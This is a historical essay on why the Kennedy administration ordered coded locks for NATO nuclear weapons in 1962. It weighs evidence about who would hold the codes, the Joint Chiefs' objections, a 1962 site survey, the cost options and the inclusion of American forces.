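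McNamara objected outright to delegation at a meeting in January 1963. According to the minutes, as described in Common Dreams' opinion article *More We Learn About Nuclear Past More Accident Seems Likely* (2014), he wanted only the president to have responsibility for launching nuclear weapons. He cited two air crashes, in North Carolina and Texas, in which he said a nuclear explosion had been avoided by the slightest margin. His reasoning appears to have been close to Stern's two years earlier, that a commander with advance permission might mistake an accident for an attack. But he spoke seven months after the directive on locks, so the minutes are weak evidence of what he thought when Kennedy signed it.

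### Where the code is

A disturbed sergeant, a colonel about to lose his guns and a general with a letter from the president might each fire a nuclear weapon without a new order. A lock affects them very differently, depending mostly on who has the code.

| Who wants to fire | Code at the weapon site | Code at SACEUR's headquarters | Code in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disturbed individual at the site | He needs his partner's half of the code | He has no code | He has no code |
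| A local commander under pressure | He can fire if his custodians obey him | He must persuade headquarters | He must persuade the president |
| SACEUR, if he had advance permission | He can order the site to fire | He can release the code himself | He has permission but no usable weapon |

If the code were kept at the site, the lock would do little to stop a local commander from acting without orders, because the custodians holding the two halves of the code would probably be his subordinates and might be as frightened as he was.

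Moving the code up to SACEUR's headquarters would have taken the decision away from the battalion and the air base. That would have been enough to keep lower units from widening a war, provided that headquarters stayed calm. But if the front were collapsing, Norstad or his successor would have known it and might have wanted to fire too. If he also had advance permission, he could have released the code without disobeying anyone.

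Only a code held in Washington would have physically obstructed the most senior commanders. It would also have cancelled predelegation in practice, since a general who could not reach the president could not get the code from him. The commanders' objection that a weapon which depends on a message may be useless in a war is strongest against this arrangement. A government could compromise by giving the code to a few headquarters likely to survive, as with the general over Omaha, but an American at any of them could then act without asking the president.

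The most alarming case is a disturbed senior commander. Peter George's novel *Red Alert* (1958) is about a dying, obsessed American general who sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. A lock would have stopped him only if his superiors had kept the code from him.

### Screening and the second person

The armed forces could say that they had already dealt with the risk of a single unbalanced man. They screened the people who handled weapons, and the two-man rule forbade anyone to be alone with a weapon.

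Iklé had asked for both a two-person requirement and a lock, which fail in different ways. A second person can notice that his partner is behaving strangely, which a lock cannot do, but he may be slow, afraid or junior in rank, or he may agree with what his partner is doing. The Sandia Corporation report listed the two-man rule among the effective precautions against human error. According to the report, however, existing precautions did not necessarily work as well against a person or group who wanted the weapon to explode.

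While finishing that report, Stevens also feared that the military's manuals and training for technicians were so thorough that they could show a bad actor how the weapons worked (National Security Archive, 2022). He recommended cutting unnecessary detail from the manuals and giving them to fewer people. A technician who understood the wiring might need only a short time alone with a weapon, and the two-man rule prevented this only if everyone followed it.

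Screening also had limits. In 1958 a sergeant trusted to maintain special weapons threatened to fire a pistol at a nuclear bomb in a suicide attempt. His supervisors talked him out of it. Officials confirmed the story in November 1962, when the Defense Department ordered strict screening in all the services, according to Realtime1960s, a website that presents the decade's news day by day. One official said that a bullet might have set off the bomb's conventional explosive but could not have caused a nuclear explosion.

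A coded lock would not have helped with that sergeant, because it blocks the arming signals, and a man with a pistol can set off the conventional explosive without them. The case is better evidence that an unstable person could get close to a bomb than that he could have caused a nuclear explosion. The safety group had written in January 1958 that a nuclear detonation would take equipment, time and knowledge of the circuits.

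The date of the screening order is stronger evidence against the objection. In June 1962 Kennedy directed that weapons in NATO commands have locks, five months before the Pentagon ordered strict screening across all the services. Some screening already existed, and Iklé's study had helped to start it, but the Pentagon evidently did not consider it sufficient. Better screening would not have guarded against Stern's pilot at Lincoln or a commander about to lose his weapons, since both could have been sane. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams 1991) treats stable personnel and effective safeguards on use as separate requirements, much as Iklé did in 1958.

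## The case that locks were needless or dangerous

Officers could point to precautions other than screening. The Joint Chiefs of Staff held that orders, guards and a single chain of command already controlled the weapons in Europe. They believed a lock would add a new way for a weapon to fail when a commander needed it.

### The control that already existed

After the Paris meeting of 1957, the Chiefs drew up the custody plan under which Norstad held the warheads and could release them only with approval from higher authority. According to the Department of Defense history, they thought the plan gave "very definite centralized control" over the whole stockpile.

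The rules that went with the plan required custody to be consistent with "the principle of military readiness", which meant short reaction times and weapons spread out near their users. By that standard, a safeguard that slowed a squadron down was a bad one, even if it made theft harder. The Defense Department set no minimum standard for units on quick reaction alert. It let each commander draft his own custody arrangements because he knew how fast his units had to move, though he was also the officer who most wanted readiness. The Chiefs and the Secretary of Defense were then supposed to examine the drafts.

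The Chiefs defended this system against the new administration. When Acheson's review proposed a different strategy in 1961, they answered that NATO's existing strategy, as SACEUR interpreted it, "adequately contemplates a flexible response", and that the modernization of nuclear forces had to continue. They also argued that nobody should expect one device to increase both safety and readiness.

Opponents of the locks got some support that year from General Partridge, who found the existing controls adequate. His committee also called Norstad's deployments "appropriate to the situation", according to the National Security Archive's account, reprinted by OpEdNews.

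The Chiefs still described the existing controls as sufficient while they carried out Kennedy's directive to install the locks. Lemnitzer's *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas* (1962) contains the scripts of briefings that the Joint Staff gave McGeorge Bundy on 8 September. The briefers told him that "administrative and physical safeguards" ensured nobody could use an American weapon in Europe until the president authorized it. They listed permissive devices among Norstad's nuclear "problem areas". By then the Chiefs had already sent the Secretary of Defense a schedule for installing the locks.

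The same attitude led them to object a month later to a fresh order for the Jupiter crews. The History News Network quotes Nitze as saying that, in their view, the order "compromises their standing instructions". An army depends on soldiers treating the first order as binding, and repeating it suggests that they might not. Officers could reasonably have taken a lock as a sign of the same doubt.

### Norstad and the inspectors

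Norstad's recorded objection in these years was to an inspection rather than to locks. In the summer of 1960 the State Department tried to send an officer, evidently John Millar, to see typical sites. It chose him from its European bureau partly to play down its lawyers' interest. He got as far as Paris, but Norstad objected to a unilateral American inspection of NATO bases, according to the State Department paper of 28 February 1961.

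This point had some merit, since the bases belonged to allies and Norstad answered to the alliance as well as to Washington. State Department officials thought their own haste might have been part of the trouble, and began planning a joint tour with the Defense Department. According to the account in OpEdNews, Philip Farley, who handled atomic affairs there, also suggested that a senior colleague try to win Norstad over during one of the general's visits to Washington.

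General Loper then tried to settle the question. On 17 February 1961 he wrote to Farley that he believed everyone agreed that American commanders overseas were responsible for custody there, through the Defense Department's chain of command. He suggested reconsidering the joint tour because of Norstad's concern. But he enclosed a personal message from Norstad that was milder than Loper's letter. Norstad did not oppose a State Department inspection, but he wanted Washington to decide whether the sites needed inspecting and, if so, by whom and how.

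The Pentagon was therefore more protective of Norstad's authority than Norstad was, at least by February. Its position also had an obvious weakness, because the department called the existing safeguards adequate while discouraging the base visit needed to judge them.

### "We can be disarmed"

Lemnitzer, the outgoing chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave the military case in person to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on 18 September 1962. He said the Chiefs understood why the lock had been developed and that it served "a useful purpose in certain areas", by which he meant places where foreigners might get hold of a weapon.

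He worried about moving too fast, and about putting locks on weapons strictly in American custody, where he saw no opportunity for a foreigner to reach them. He wanted planners to ask first whether a lock would prevent misuse by other nationals, and then whether it would leave commanders enough flexibility. He warned, in effect, that "we can be disarmed" by a rushed device that kept commanders from using their weapons effectively.

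His example was a failure of communications, not a mechanical failure of the lock. He said everyone knew that communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war. If an explosion destroyed a headquarters, American troops might be left with weapons that did not work. He reviewed the transcript that October and personally approved the corrections, so the warning was probably not careless.

Lemnitzer took this so seriously because he did not believe that NATO could hold off a Soviet army equipped with tactical nuclear weapons by conventional means alone. He did want stronger conventional forces, and thought about 30 divisions the minimum for the central part of the front, where Norstad's latest estimate was a little over 26. The Joint Staff's briefing rated only seven of the roughly 23 divisions that a recent study counted in the central region for the first day of a war as good or excellent.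 A lock that stayed shut would have disabled the weapons that commanders were counting on to make up for the weaker divisions.

The Pentagon had earlier made the same distinction as Lemnitzer between allied and American forces. In February 1961 the AEC delayed carrying out Eisenhower's last directive on dispersal, partly because it doubted that sending more weapons to Western Europe was wise. The Joint Chiefs protested. In April the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatrick, advised Kennedy to hold back further weapons meant for allied forces and release the rest. He argued that keeping the newest weapons from American units could weaken the U.S. plan for nuclear war.

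Holifield welcomed Lemnitzer's answer because his committee also doubted that weapons in American hands needed locks. Neither man discussed an American who might fire without orders. Lemnitzer's distinction makes sense only if foreigners are the only danger, and it offered Kennedy no protection against Stern's mistaken pilot or a battalion commander about to lose his rockets.

### When the headquarters is gone

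Suppose, as in Lemnitzer's example, that an American missile battalion in Germany has coded locks on its warheads. The battalion belongs to a corps, a formation of several divisions, which comes under the theatre headquarters near Paris. The president authorizes the use of nuclear weapons, but a Soviet bomb destroys the headquarters before it can pass on the number that opens the locks. Washington then reaches the battalion by another route and orders it to fire.

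If a single Soviet bomb destroyed the theatre headquarters and no one else had the code, a battalion with a valid order could not use its weapon, and neither could any other unit that depended on that headquarters. If the corps also had the code, its commander could pass it down once he had checked the order. If the battalion's own custodians had it, they could unlock the warheads at once.

Some invented figures can illustrate the drawbacks of each step. In this example, each headquarters has a one-in-five chance, independent of the others, of being lost before it passes on the number. Each holder of the number has a one-in-a-thousand chance of releasing it without a proper order during a crisis. There is one theatre headquarters, with five corps and a hundred units under it, and each higher level keeps a copy of any number held below it.

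| Lowest level with the number | Chance that the battalion gets a valid order but no number | Chance of at least one improper release | Who can no longer physically stop whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre | 20 percent | 0.1 percent | The president cannot stop SACEUR |
| Corps | 4 percent | 0.6 percent | SACEUR cannot stop a corps commander |
| Unit | Close to zero | About 10 percent | The corps commander cannot stop the unit |

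The real figures were unknown, and the losses were unlikely to be independent, because an enemy would aim at both headquarters. A frightened battalion commander might also be far more likely than a theatre commander to release the number improperly. These corrections make the corps look less safe as a compromise, but each extra copy still makes the weapon more likely to work and adds another person who can make it work without permission.

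A lock still has some value when the code is held at unit level. An allied pilot or guard who takes the weapon still lacks the code, unless he can also take it from the American custodians. But the lock no longer physically prevents the Americans who hold the code from using the weapon. That might have been acceptable for the alert aircraft at allied bases, where the worry was mostly about the ally.

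Wiesner had already answered the military's objections in his memorandum of 29 May, attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He wrote that people now generally agreed the equipment would not make the weapons less mechanically reliable, because it was simple and easy to install. This was slightly optimistic, since Sandia's engineers soon accepted a small loss of redundancy in the Jupiter warhead. But nobody seems to have produced evidence that the locks would often jam.

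He conceded that a weapon would not work if the number never arrived, which he called a problem of "communication and management". In the simplest case, he thought, headquarters could send the number wherever it could send a "go" code, and it had to be able to send a "go" code to have any control at all.

This is a good reply to part of Lemnitzer's example. If the destroyed headquarters never sent an order and no other order arrives, the custodians are not supposed to release the weapon, so the lock prevents only what the rules already forbade. The lock does harm when a valid order gets through and the number does not, or when a commander has advance permission to act without an order. Signallers could reduce the risk of a missing number by sending it with the order or storing copies in several places, but they could do little for a general with advance permission whom nobody could reach.

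Wiesner's last answer was that the government could change its mind and release the number to the American custodian in the field. A president could keep the number high in the chain of command in peacetime and pass it down as war approached. If he waited too long, communications might already have failed, but if he acted early, he would loosen control during the kind of crisis in which Pender expected people to be tempted.

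The choice of level also affected the engineering, because the lock's developers needed to know where in the chain of command the code would be kept. This explanation comes from a memorandum published by the National Security Archive and apparently signed by General Maxwell Taylor, who followed Lemnitzer as chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

Both sides could cite the state of communications in 1962. Norstad's staff were building a system that bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to give him a direct line to the custodians, and they planned mobile stations to relay messages if an enemy knocked out the normal chain. Lemnitzer told the committee that the improvements would be working within months. The Secretary of Defense had also ordered a study of the network from each weapon site up to Norstad's headquarters, and Norstad was to send unannounced practice release messages through it.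 Lemnitzer gave the committee his warning before the results were due, which he expected to be about 1 October.

In *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program*, Pender noted that those who briefed the April survey party at Norstad's American headquarters outside Paris seemed confused about the meaning of the messages that would release the weapons. This supported Lemnitzer's fear that the number needed to open a lock might not get through. It also weakened the claim that the existing chain of command was adequate, because weapons without locks depended on the same messages.

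### How far guards and procedures got

The survey comes closest to testing whether the United States could have managed without locks. Nine officials from the Defense Department and the AEC, with three observers, visited ten sites in April 1962, before any weapon there had the new locks. At the end, Dwight Ink of the AEC reported that colleagues who had seen the sites about a year earlier were impressed by the progress.

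Security was best at the Army depots. Each bunker had two locks, one of them a combination lock, and the arming plugs were kept in a separate combination safe, with American custodians always present. At one depot four custodians stayed inside the fence, at least two of them awake and on post, and someone checked on them by telephone every fifteen minutes. German guards outside called in on a staggered schedule, so that one reported every five minutes. At one site the Americans by themselves could have destroyed the weapons in about twenty minutes. A thief would have had to get past several barriers quickly, and none of those barriers required a new part inside the weapon.

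Screening also had some effect. At an Air Force base, the reliability program had ended two men's access to the weapons: a cryptographer with unexpected family problems and a custodian his superiors considered a "shaky character".

The same service was less careful at its storage area in Germany. One American controlled the gate, and his partner under the two-man rule was a German translator. Nobody seemed to have told the translator to keep an American from entering a bunker alone. The alarm rang in the gatehouse and could be switched off there. These faults were easy to fix, and the local Americans already planned to move the alarm control.

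Other procedures conflicted with each other. A joint office of the Defense Department and the AEC authorized Americans to share secret information with allied crews for a fixed training period, often ninety days. If an American saw a crew mishandle a weapon after that period ended, he could tell them to stop but could not explain the mistake until Washington renewed the authorization.

Guards helped least at the alert sites. The German base had a seven-man team to deal with intruders, fifty more men who had to arrive within twenty minutes, and a brigade that could reinforce them. These troops were a serious defence against saboteurs, but they were all German, so adding more of them did nothing to stop German forces from using the bombs and could have made it harder for the Americans to intervene.

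Better arrangements were possible without a lock. Pender suggested putting armed aircraft and missiles inside areas that only Americans controlled, as the Army did with its depots. He also suggested exchanging troops between allies, so that no country's forces guarded the weapons assigned to them. The first change would have required many more Americans, and the second the agreement of several governments. The American commander at a Jupiter base planned to keep a support group of 300 to 400 men, but Pender doubted that they could reach the scattered launch sites in time without aircraft.

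The Defense Department was also considering replacing the American officer's launch key with a combination lock. Pender thought this would gain some time, but a determined intruder who had got the officer out of the way could still reach the wiring and launch the missile. If the warhead had contained a coded switch, it would not have exploded even if he launched the missile.

The survey supports Lemnitzer's willingness to accept locks on weapons in allied hands, but it cannot settle his argument about weapons that only Americans held, because the party went to look at allied units.

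The improvements might not have lasted either. During the tour, General Alness, the deputy commander of the American air forces in Europe, told some of the party that he urgently needed to scatter the alert aircraft, perhaps one or two at a time, to isolated, makeshift airstrips where a Soviet attack was less likely to hit them. Pender replied that Washington already thought its control over the dispersed weapons was too weak. Each new airstrip would have needed its own custodians, guards and telephone lines. Locks would have moved with the bombs, but someone would still have had to get the codes to each airstrip.

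## Why the 1962 directive covered American forces too

Lemnitzer and Holifield accepted locks on weapons that foreigners might reach but doubted that weapons in purely American hands needed them. Kennedy had already gone further by the time they discussed it in September 1962. In National Security Action Memorandum 160, on 6 June, he committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in the NATO commands or on its way there, "for both non-U.S. and U.S. forces", but did not say why he included American forces.

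Kennedy's choice of which weapons to lock is better evidence of his fears than the hardware is. If he had worried only about allies, he could have locked only the weapons meant for allied units and saved more than half the money.

### The lock in the Berlin crisis

On 6 April 1961, Kennedy asked for better protection against "unauthorized use" of the weapons in Europe. The order's title in the Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* does not specify who the unauthorized user might be. On 31 August, less than three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, Kennedy asked McNamara to have General Partridge's task force urgently review the custody and deployment of the weapons in Europe and the communications that controlled them. By October, McNamara had ordered the development of the link, and the Berlin crisis had increased impatience for it.

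McNamara forwarded a preliminary report on 7 October. Kennedy also received a memorandum explaining it, *NATO Nuclear Safeguards* (1961), which the National Security Archive attributes to Rusk. Partridge called for stricter custody of allied weapons in one part of the report and endorsed the lock in another, on command and communications. There, he raised the lock right after the orders that kept American field units from firing without Norstad's authority.

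According to Rusk's summary, Partridge wanted stricter custody because someone might seize an ally's bomb, and a lock at least partly because an American unit might fire one. He may not have separated the two reasons so clearly. Rusk told Kennedy that the custodians, who looked after the warheads for allied units, would receive the combination only when someone authorized firing.

Norstad shared some of this worry about units at the front. He had told Kennedy that he wanted to avoid giving them nuclear weapons, since they might feel pressed to fire before the enemy could destroy or capture the weapons. At other times he had talked of putting special nuclear units under the highest headquarters that could still use them effectively, on the model of corps artillery. Acheson's report had recommended studying both ideas. Partridge's task force knew of no plan to carry out either one, and its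 members admitted that they had not focused on deployment during their trip to Europe. Their report approved Norstad's deployments in a single sentence, which they added after someone pointed out that the first draft had skipped one of Kennedy's main questions.

Norstad was among the officials who worried about American commanders in 1961, and he meant his own subordinates near the border. The officials' concern was therefore not necessarily about the generals.

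The memorandum came with a draft letter in which Kennedy would ask McNamara what Norstad had in mind and whether his idea would affect the Davy Crockett, at least until the lock was ready. That weapon was useful only in the hands of front-line troops, and Norstad did not want those troops to have nuclear weapons.

### A condition for sending more warheads

While these studies went on, the administration held back most new warheads for allied forces. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and Bundy stopped the shipments until plans for the locks were under way. On 1 May 1962 Bundy, Gilpatric and AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg told Holifield and senior members of his committee that the president had decided to resume them. The government's record of the meeting, *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), is the best evidence of what the administration wanted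 from the lock a month before the directive.

About 500 American warheads had gone to Europe for allied forces by early 1961. The Defense Department now proposed to send roughly 1,000 more, mostly for air defence and the battlefield, with about 125 for strike aircraft. Kennedy's conditions were that Turkish strike aircraft get no weapons yet and that he could review the shipments if NATO's strategy changed. He also ordered locks for the Jupiter missiles as a top priority, with other weapons to follow.

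Seaborg expected to start installing locks on the Jupiters later that summer, followed by bombs for strike aircraft and the Army's Sergeant and Pershing missiles. When Holifield asked about timing, Gilpatric admitted that the new warheads would go to Europe before the locks were in place. The plan for locks had evidently reassured Kennedy enough to let the shipments resume.

John Conway, who had become the committee's executive director, asked whether the administration would tell the public how custody worked on the alert aircraft. He was told that it had done so in general terms, but that giving details would be undesirable until the lock had made American custody "more effective". The lock was described here as a remedy for weak control over allied aircraft, much as Holifield understood it.

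The laboratories had little guidance on the subject. Taylor visited them, apparently in the first half of 1962, when he was Kennedy's military adviser, and described the visit in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (Taylor, 1962). Sandia was concentrating on a simple lock for the Jupiter, which would delay an intruder by two to four hours if he knew how to take a warhead apart. Livermore's scientists wanted something that could also resist tampering. They were designing against an ally who seized a weapon, a psychotic who tried to fire one, a saboteur, and a thief who took a whole bomb, but their list did not include a sane American officer who fired without orders.

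Taylor added that the scientists had started this work on their own initiative and set their own objectives. The National Security Archive uses two of Livermore's dangers, the ally and the psychotic, in a headline about why the United States sought the locks. The headline fairly describes what Livermore had in mind. Taylor's account is weaker evidence of why Kennedy ordered Sandia's simpler lock for American units, because the device Taylor described would take several years to perfect and could not go into existing weapons.

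### Wiesner's four objectives

Wiesner's memorandum of 29 May 1962 is the only paper that Kennedy cited in his order. Kennedy had asked him what the equipment could do, how soon, and at what cost, and Wiesner had consulted the AEC and the Defense Department. He told the president that the scope of the program depended on what he wanted the lock to achieve, and listed four possible objectives in order of increasing technical difficulty:

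1. To guard against a single psychotic person, which he thought existing precautions already did in part.
2. To meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. To prevent unauthorized use by "our own or allied military forces" in a time of high tension or in combat.
4. To make sure that a weapon would be useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it by force.

Wiesner trusted the available hardware on the first and third, left the second outside his review, and said the fourth would need further development. Only the third mentions American units. Taylor's estimate of two to four hours helps explain why Wiesner judged the third and fourth differently. A battalion under attack might have less time than that, and it probably would not have anyone who could take a warhead apart. Rebels who held a Jupiter base for a week would have had enough time, but they would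 still have needed to find someone with the skill.

The "Colonel's Revolt" that Holifield described to Lemnitzer belongs mainly under the fourth objective, so the lock Kennedy bought was weaker against a coup, the committee's most dramatic fear, than against troops who lost their nerve or their patience. This doesn't prove that he bought it to restrain such troops. He might have accepted a partial defence against a coup because nothing better was ready.

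The White House released Wiesner's memorandum with passages cut out, some of them next to his judgment on psychotics and troops. The missing text presumably describes the equipment's limitations, which he mentions in the same sentence as that judgment. Wiesner left the choice of objective to Kennedy. He wrote that the cost was small and the work technically possible, so Kennedy could decide "solely in terms of broad policy considerations".

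### Five programs and what they cost

The AEC had estimated the cost of five programs for Wiesner, each wider than the one before:

| Option | Weapons that would get locks | Estimated completion | Total cost | Cost in fiscal year 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft normally on quick reaction alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million | $2.9 million |
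| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million | $7.8 million |
| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces, including those British systems | December 1963 | $10.2 million | $8.7 million |
| IV | Everything in option III, plus American weapons committed to NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million | $10.7 million |
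| V | Everything in option IV, plus American weapons based in Britain and those for naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million | $10.7 million |

Some of the digits are faint in the declassified copies. The administration later asked Congress for $23.3 million, which fits the largest total.

Option I would have covered the two places where Pender found American control weakest, the Jupiter sites and the allied alert aircraft. By then the plan allowed for four alert aircraft in each squadron, twice as many as in 1960. Option I would have cost about an eighth as much as option V, and the AEC expected to finish it fourteen months earlier.

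The National Security Archive suggests, in a piece reprinted by OpEdNews, that option I was "perhaps" rejected because it was inequitable. That could be right, but it explains only part of the choice. Kennedy could have treated the allies equally with one another by choosing option III, which covered every weapon assigned to any of them. Option V added $13.2 million and eight months to option III, and all the additional weapons it covered were for American forces.

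Kennedy chose option V eight days after Wiesner signed the memorandum. The extra cost may have mattered less to him than the totals suggest, because options IV and V would have cost the same in fiscal year 1963 and differed only in later budgets.

### The quarrel over parity

Holifield's committee thought that it knew why the administration was extending restrictions to Americans. It blamed a principle that officials called parity or uniformity.

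At the 1 May briefing Gilpatric had argued that the United States could not deny allies comparable weapons when NATO gave them the same missions as American forces. The Germans, for example, could hardly build up to twelve divisions and hold a large part of the front without the weapons their neighbours had. Bundy agreed that forces with the same mission should have the same kinds of weapons. He also thought that NATO's members might build their own nuclear forces unless the alliance held together in a single nuclear position.

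Holifield refused to accept parity. He said the Europeans had not met their commitments in conventional forces, and he thought more nuclear weapons would make them less likely to do so. Senator Henry Jackson wanted the allies to arm their strike aircraft with conventional weapons and leave the nuclear ones to Americans. Bundy conceded that parity was "not an absolute".

Kennedy had decided that no aircraft on quick reaction alert, American or allied, should carry a two-stage thermonuclear weapon, in which a first explosion sets off a much larger one. The committee was content to keep these weapons off allied aircraft but did not want the rule to apply to American ones. According to the record, Gilpatric answered that the Pentagon was studying the role of strike aircraft. The committee concluded that Americans had to give up the weapons because allies could not have them, though Gilpatric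 did not say this.

On 14 May several members wrote to Kennedy to oppose uniform treatment. They were probably responding to this briefing, as neither Wiesner's memorandum nor the directive existed yet. The letter is evidence that the administration was already discussing uniformity when it decided on locks, but not that uniformity was Kennedy's reason for the decision.

The Archive's commentary in the OpEdNews reprint also summarizes a letter from committee members, almost certainly the same one. The members wanted nuclear weapons moved back from the front so that a commander about to be overrun by a stronger conventional force would not decide on his own to fire them. Norstad had the same worry, and the summary does not limit it to foreign commanders. The committee had therefore considered the danger that best justifies a lock on an American weapon, but it preferred to address that danger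 by keeping the weapons farther from the front.

A second letter is harder to date. A staff note prepared for the September meeting with Lemnitzer says that members wrote to Kennedy on 29 May 1961 about the danger of installing locks on all weapons before anyone had experience with them. The year is probably a mistake. In May 1961 Kennedy had not decided to install locks anywhere, and the note mentions the letter right after the request for $23.3 million, which dates from 1962. But 29 May 1962 is also a little odd, because the directive came eight days later. Either the members had heard that it was coming, or the typist copied the date of Wiesner's memorandum.

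By September, Holifield supported the program but still objected to its scope. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy transcript, he told Lemnitzer that the administration had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated". He wanted the link used "in a discriminatory way", against saboteurs and spies, and not as a "fail safe type of thing", by which he presumably meant a general safeguard against American forces attacking by mistake or without orders. He thought a lock on an American ship might delay its crew for no benefit.

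Holifield turned directly to uniformity, so he evidently saw a connection, but most of his examples were about what the United States gave its allies. He said that supplying the Honest John rocket to one country did not oblige the United States to supply it to every other, and that England's getting a submarine did not entitle Italy to one. Lemnitzer agreed, and pointed out that NATO would have had fifteen strategic air forces if uniformity had been the main rule. Neither point explains why an American bomb needed a lock. Holifield's better example was the two-stage weapons, which American alert units, like the allies, had by then given up.

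### American units in battle

Bellovin (2004) calls misuse by allies the original motivation for the lock and lists "rogue (or pressured)" American troops among the other dangers it guards against. The committee's account supports his explanation of how the lock won political backing. Kennedy could still have had an additional reason for ordering so many locks.

Some evidence suggests that the directive was deliberately meant to restrain American commanders. Wiesner named them before the allies in his third objective. Partridge's report had also connected the lock with orders to American field units, and Acheson had argued that poor safeguards would compromise the president's ability to keep a conventional war from turning nuclear. An unlocked rocket in an American battalion could undermine that ability as easily as one in a German battalion.

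The carriers fit this explanation especially well. Only Americans guarded their magazines and flew their aircraft. A spy or a disturbed sailor might have reached a bomb on board, but Wiesner thought existing precautions partly dealt with the danger from disturbed individuals. The most obvious added benefit of locking a carrier's bombs was to keep an American captain or pilot from using one before the president allowed it.

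Even so, Kennedy's directive covered only the NATO commands, not every American who might have acted alone. Option V mentioned the aircraft on the carriers but no submarines, although the White House had told the committee on 1 May that the United States was about to commit Polaris submarines to the alliance. A submarine captain was harder to supervise than a battalion commander in Germany, so the omission suggests that Kennedy was not trying to restrain American officers in general.

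The directive's scope makes more sense if Kennedy was mainly worried about a war in Europe that began with conventional weapons, with commanders of several nationalities close to the fighting. That would help explain why it left out submarines in the Mediterranean, which Soviet ground forces could not overrun. Submarines were also hard to reach by radio, so a lock might have left their missiles useless.

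### Sparing the allies

Kennedy's advisers almost certainly saw the political value of locking American and allied weapons alike. If American crews at a German airfield had unlocked bombs while the German squadron next to them had locked ones, the Germans would have seen every day that Washington did not trust them. Locking all the bombs would have let American diplomats describe the measure as a general improvement in safety.

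Kennedy was thinking about this kind of problem when he signed the directive. In it, he told McNamara to consult Rusk before setting the installation schedule, because of the "political problems" that came from having some weapons assigned to American forces and others to allies. That instruction is the strongest direct evidence of a wish not to single anyone out, but it concerns the order of installation. Kennedy could have decided to lock everything for military reasons and then had McNamara ask Rusk how to do it without offending anyone.

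Equal treatment may explain option V's coverage of American units in Britain better than battlefield danger does, since bases there were far from Soviet ground forces. Under option IV, British units would have had locks on their American weapons, while American units based in Britain would not. Option V removed that distinction, which would have been awkward to defend to the United States' closest ally.

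The wish to avoid embarrassing comparisons at shared bases is a less convincing explanation for including the carriers. An ally might have noticed that carrier aircraft with NATO targets were exempt, but few allied officers would have seen the bombs. If that had been Kennedy's only aim, he could have added the American weapons in Britain and left out the Navy's.

### One stockpile

A single rule would also have been easier to administer. Suppose a depot in Germany holds twenty identical bombs, ten for a German squadron and ten for an American one. If only the German squadron's bombs have locks, the custodians need two sets of procedures and have to keep the bombs apart. In a crisis Norstad might want to give the Germans one of the American squadron's bombs, and he would have to either hand it over without a lock or wait while technicians installed one.

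Neither Wiesner nor Kennedy gave convenience as a reason, and the AEC's estimates are evidence against it. The agency priced allied and American weapons separately, so it evidently believed it could convert one group without the other. Including the American weapons more than doubled the cost. Option V would not have produced one simple system either, since the AEC proposed different devices for different weapons. Convenience may have made a wide program more attractive to officials who already wanted one, but it does not explain well why they wanted it.

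The order probably covered American forces mainly to keep the president in control during a European war. That purpose fits Wiesner's third objective, Partridge's reason for the lock, and the inclusion of the carriers. Concern for allied feelings probably also made a narrower order unattractive, and may have determined how weapons in Britain were treated. Kennedy left no explanation of his own, so the relative weight of the two reasons is a matter of judgment.

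### What got a lock first

Sandia converted its first two Jupiter warheads in September 1962, and the AEC expected the $23 million program to last until August 1964. When Holifield met Lemnitzer on 18 September 1962, he was still talking about the money as a request. A common account mistakenly says that the government finished installing the locks that month, at a cost of $23 million.

The Jupiter missiles got locks first because Kennedy had made them a priority when he resumed shipments to the allies. They stood among host-country crews and guards, so judging by the order of work alone, the allied danger looks more urgent than the American one. If the administration had most feared an American battalion commander, it might have started with the Army's short-range weapons.

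But engineering also influenced the order. Sandia already had a design for the Jupiter, while the smaller weapons were harder to fit. The Davy Crockett is the clearest example. Norstad's argument implied that it was one of the riskiest weapons, and defense officials had hoped to lock it, according to the commentary in the OpEdNews reprint, but the locks turned out to be too heavy. Its omission reflects the limits of the equipment in 1962 and is weak evidence of whether anyone trusted the soldiers who carried it.

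The United States soon withdrew the Jupiters. By February 1963 it planned to take them off their launchers at about the time that Polaris submarines took up station in the Mediterranean, with the first submarine expected on 28 March. On 22 March the White House issued NSAM 230, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). Kennedy was speeding up the rest of the program even though the Jupiters, which had been first in line for locks, were about to leave Europe. He must still have thought that the bombs and shorter-range missiles badly needed locks.

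In 1963 the government was willing to consider locks for Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in underground silos in the United States, but not yet to order them. Allies had no access to these missiles, so a lock could only have been a safeguard against Americans or an intruder on an American base. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), dated 10 August, put off a decision until officials had considered a feasibility study. Fourteen months earlier, Kennedy had ordered locks for American units in Europe without waiting for any experience with them, so he probably thought the danger there was greater or the engineering easier.

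Work on the NATO weapons continued well after his death. On 22 July 1964, the Pentagon sent the White House a schedule listing each weapon system, the type of device and the requirements for 1964, 1965 and 1966 (Department of Defense, *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense*, 1964). The schedule shows that installation was not finished in 1962, but it does not prove that the original program was two years late, because some of the later requirements may have been for new weapons.

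### Who received the number

Where the codes were kept would be better evidence of motive than the order in which the locks were installed, because a code could have restrained the American commander at a site only if it was kept somewhere else.

The arrangement Rusk described in October 1961, which withheld the number until the moment of firing, would have been a real check on American units. But the following May, Wiesner left open which level of command would hold the number, and assured Kennedy that he could always release it to the custodians in the field.

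Kennedy could buy the locks without deciding how tightly to use them, which may have made it easier to include American forces in the directive.

On 13 November 1963, seventeen months after the directive, Kennedy approved a process for making nuclear safety rules. In the same order, he asked McNamara and Seaborg for a summary of the general safety rules and of the procedures for the permissive link (Kennedy 1963). He was still interested in how people used the device.

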